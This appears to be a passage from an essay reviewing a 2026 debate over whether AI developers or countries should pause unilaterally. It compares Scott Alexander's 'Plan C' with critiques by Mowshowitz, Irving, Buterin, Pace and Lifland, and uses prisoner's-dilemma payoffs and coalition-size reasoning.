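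Many people who were worried about AI thought Amodei was asking for too little. In "Against SURA", Scott Alexander named their position SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined it as the view that companies taking the danger seriously must stop even if others will race on, that their worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for others.

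Alexander wanted a global pause, which he called Plan A. Plan C covered what to do if there wasn't one. In the version of Plan C he favoured, the most safety-minded developers would get as far ahead as possible, agree to pause among themselves near the point of greatest danger, and use their lead to make AI safe.

Mowshowitz (2026) went through the argument claim by claim in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He accepted Alexander's starting point that Plan A probably won't happen and that much of the hope for a good outcome therefore lies in Plan C. He called this Alexander's strongest point.

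Alexander's next claim was that SURA wrecks Plan C. If only the developers who worry about safety stop, the ones who don't will build the most powerful systems. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) made an economic version of this argument: precautions are expensive, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mowshowitz agreed that SURA would hurt Plan C if every careful company and employee followed it, but thought the effect of a few more people following it was unclear. He expected reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C.

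Alexander argued that SURA makes sense only if one holds some combination of four beliefs: that aligning AI under Plan C is nearly hopeless, that racing is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz was unsure of the first but sympathetic to the other three. He argued that SURA would not necessarily be a mistake even if all four were false, since there could be other reasons for it.

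At least one case is relevant to the dispute about resignations. In September Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment science there, echoed him. According to the introduction to Martin's interview, such warnings and a series of incidents had pushed the debate about self-improving AI into the mainstream. Mowshowitz could cite Coxon as proof that quitting gets attention, though Alexander could reply that Hubinger's words carried weight because he had stayed.

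### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving proposed that one frontier company stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research, and resume if nobody else paused. The company would move the staff to alignment and product work. It could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals, and adapt the terms as others joined.

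The repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows why the time limit matters. Each quarter, two developers get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose one company has paused and its selfish rival, with a discount factor of 0.9, is deciding whether to race.

| What the rival does | Value to the rival |
|---|---|
| Joins the pause for good | 30 |
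| Races while the company stays stopped for good | 50 |
| Races, and the company resumes after one quarter | 14 |

The rival exploits a permanent stop but joins a temporary one. Irving's company is in effect making the first move in tit for tat. If it has the same discount factor, racing from the start is worth 10 to it, joint restraint is worth 30, and a one-quarter pause that fails is worth 9. The pause is therefore worth trying if the rival is more than about 5% likely to join. A permanent stop is worth nothing if the rival races, so it would be worth trying only if that likelihood were above a third.

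These figures make Irving's plan look better than it is if lost ground is hard to recover. If a failed pause also halved the company's later income from racing, the required chance would rise from 5% to about 22%.

Alexander's side could answer that a promise to pause if others do is even safer, since the company gives up nothing until they agree. Irving denied that such promises are easier to get. A company that makes one has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies seldom do, whereas stopping first requires only an internal decision. His own plan partly shares this problem, because the company must eventually judge whether anyone has followed. Evaluators embedded at rival companies could help if they were free to report what they saw.

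A country could try the same thing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

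### Whether the fallback is another race

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, directed his criticism at Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compared it with the openly nationalistic view that America should build powerful AI first because Americans are the good guys. He found Plan C wiser in tone but thought the two were "basically the exact same thing" in practice, since under both, people who trust themselves should speed up.

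Buterin appealed to a principle he had learned partly from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did. Plan C does badly by this standard because if each of four developers believes it is the careful one, each has a reason to widen its lead, and all four race. Shaya Zarkesh had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's distrust of other labs.

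*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length a reply in which Alexander said his first choice was still a mutual pause that included governments. His second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies, and he accepted that they might fail to agree on one. He rejected the idea that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

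Ben Pace answered with his own analogies. In one, drug cartels prepare to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too.

The two sets of analogies differ in whether the better side's weapon threatens everyone. Ukraine's army does not endanger Ukrainians the way a superintelligence could endanger the company that built it. Alexander's comparison is fair if the first superintelligence can stop all later ones, and Pace's is fair if any unsafe system can cause a catastrophe.

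### How many have to hold back

Schelling's minimum coalition, *k*, is the smallest number of cooperators who do better by holding back together than if nobody had held back. Supporters of SURA think either that *k* is one or that a company should not build something so dangerous, whatever the payoffs. Everyone else in the dispute needs partners, and the number they need depends on how much time safety research takes.

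Restraint can delay the frontier only until somebody outside the coalition catches up. With the seven-month lead over Chinese models, that takes seven months if the American companies stop and fourteen if they continue at half speed, but either way the frontier ends up seven months behind where it would have been. Pacing spreads the delay out but does not make it longer. Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers give these limits:

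| Who holds back | Who catches up | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| One American developer | Another American developer | A few months |
| All the American frontier developers | Chinese developers | Usually 6 to 12 months |
| American and Chinese developers | Developers elsewhere | As long as the agreement lasts |

The first row may be generous. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month when it matters. If a month of safety work is enough, one company can supply it. If the world needs the year or two that Amodei hoped for, all the American developers together would probably still fall short unless chip restrictions held Chinese developers back. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, in which case *k* has to include China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts,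 rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

Alexander's fallback has the same structure as the Filter Pact in his essay on Moloch, with the less careful companies in the place of Mike, the farmer who wouldn't sign. But Mike could cost each of the other farmers only a dollar a month, while a single outsider could make the developers' pause useless by catching up.

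Within the coalition, the best choice depends on how rivals would respond to restraint. If they want to stop but are waiting for someone else to go first, a trial pause could start a joint one, and they might follow even a company that stopped for good. If they would exploit a permanent stop but fear a renewed race, a trial can work where SURA would fail. If they would race whatever anyone did, a trial wastes time, and the case for staying ahead is strongest.

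The last belief is also a problem for the fallback, Plan C, which relies on the leading companies to pause together at the end. Alexander could say that they will be more willing to agree then, because the danger will be clearer and stronger models will make safety research more productive. But they will also be closer to winning, and a reputation for keeping promises matters least to a company that expects to win permanently. If safety-minded leaders can be trusted to stop then, they should be even more likely to match a six-week trial pause now, when they would gain much less by cheating.
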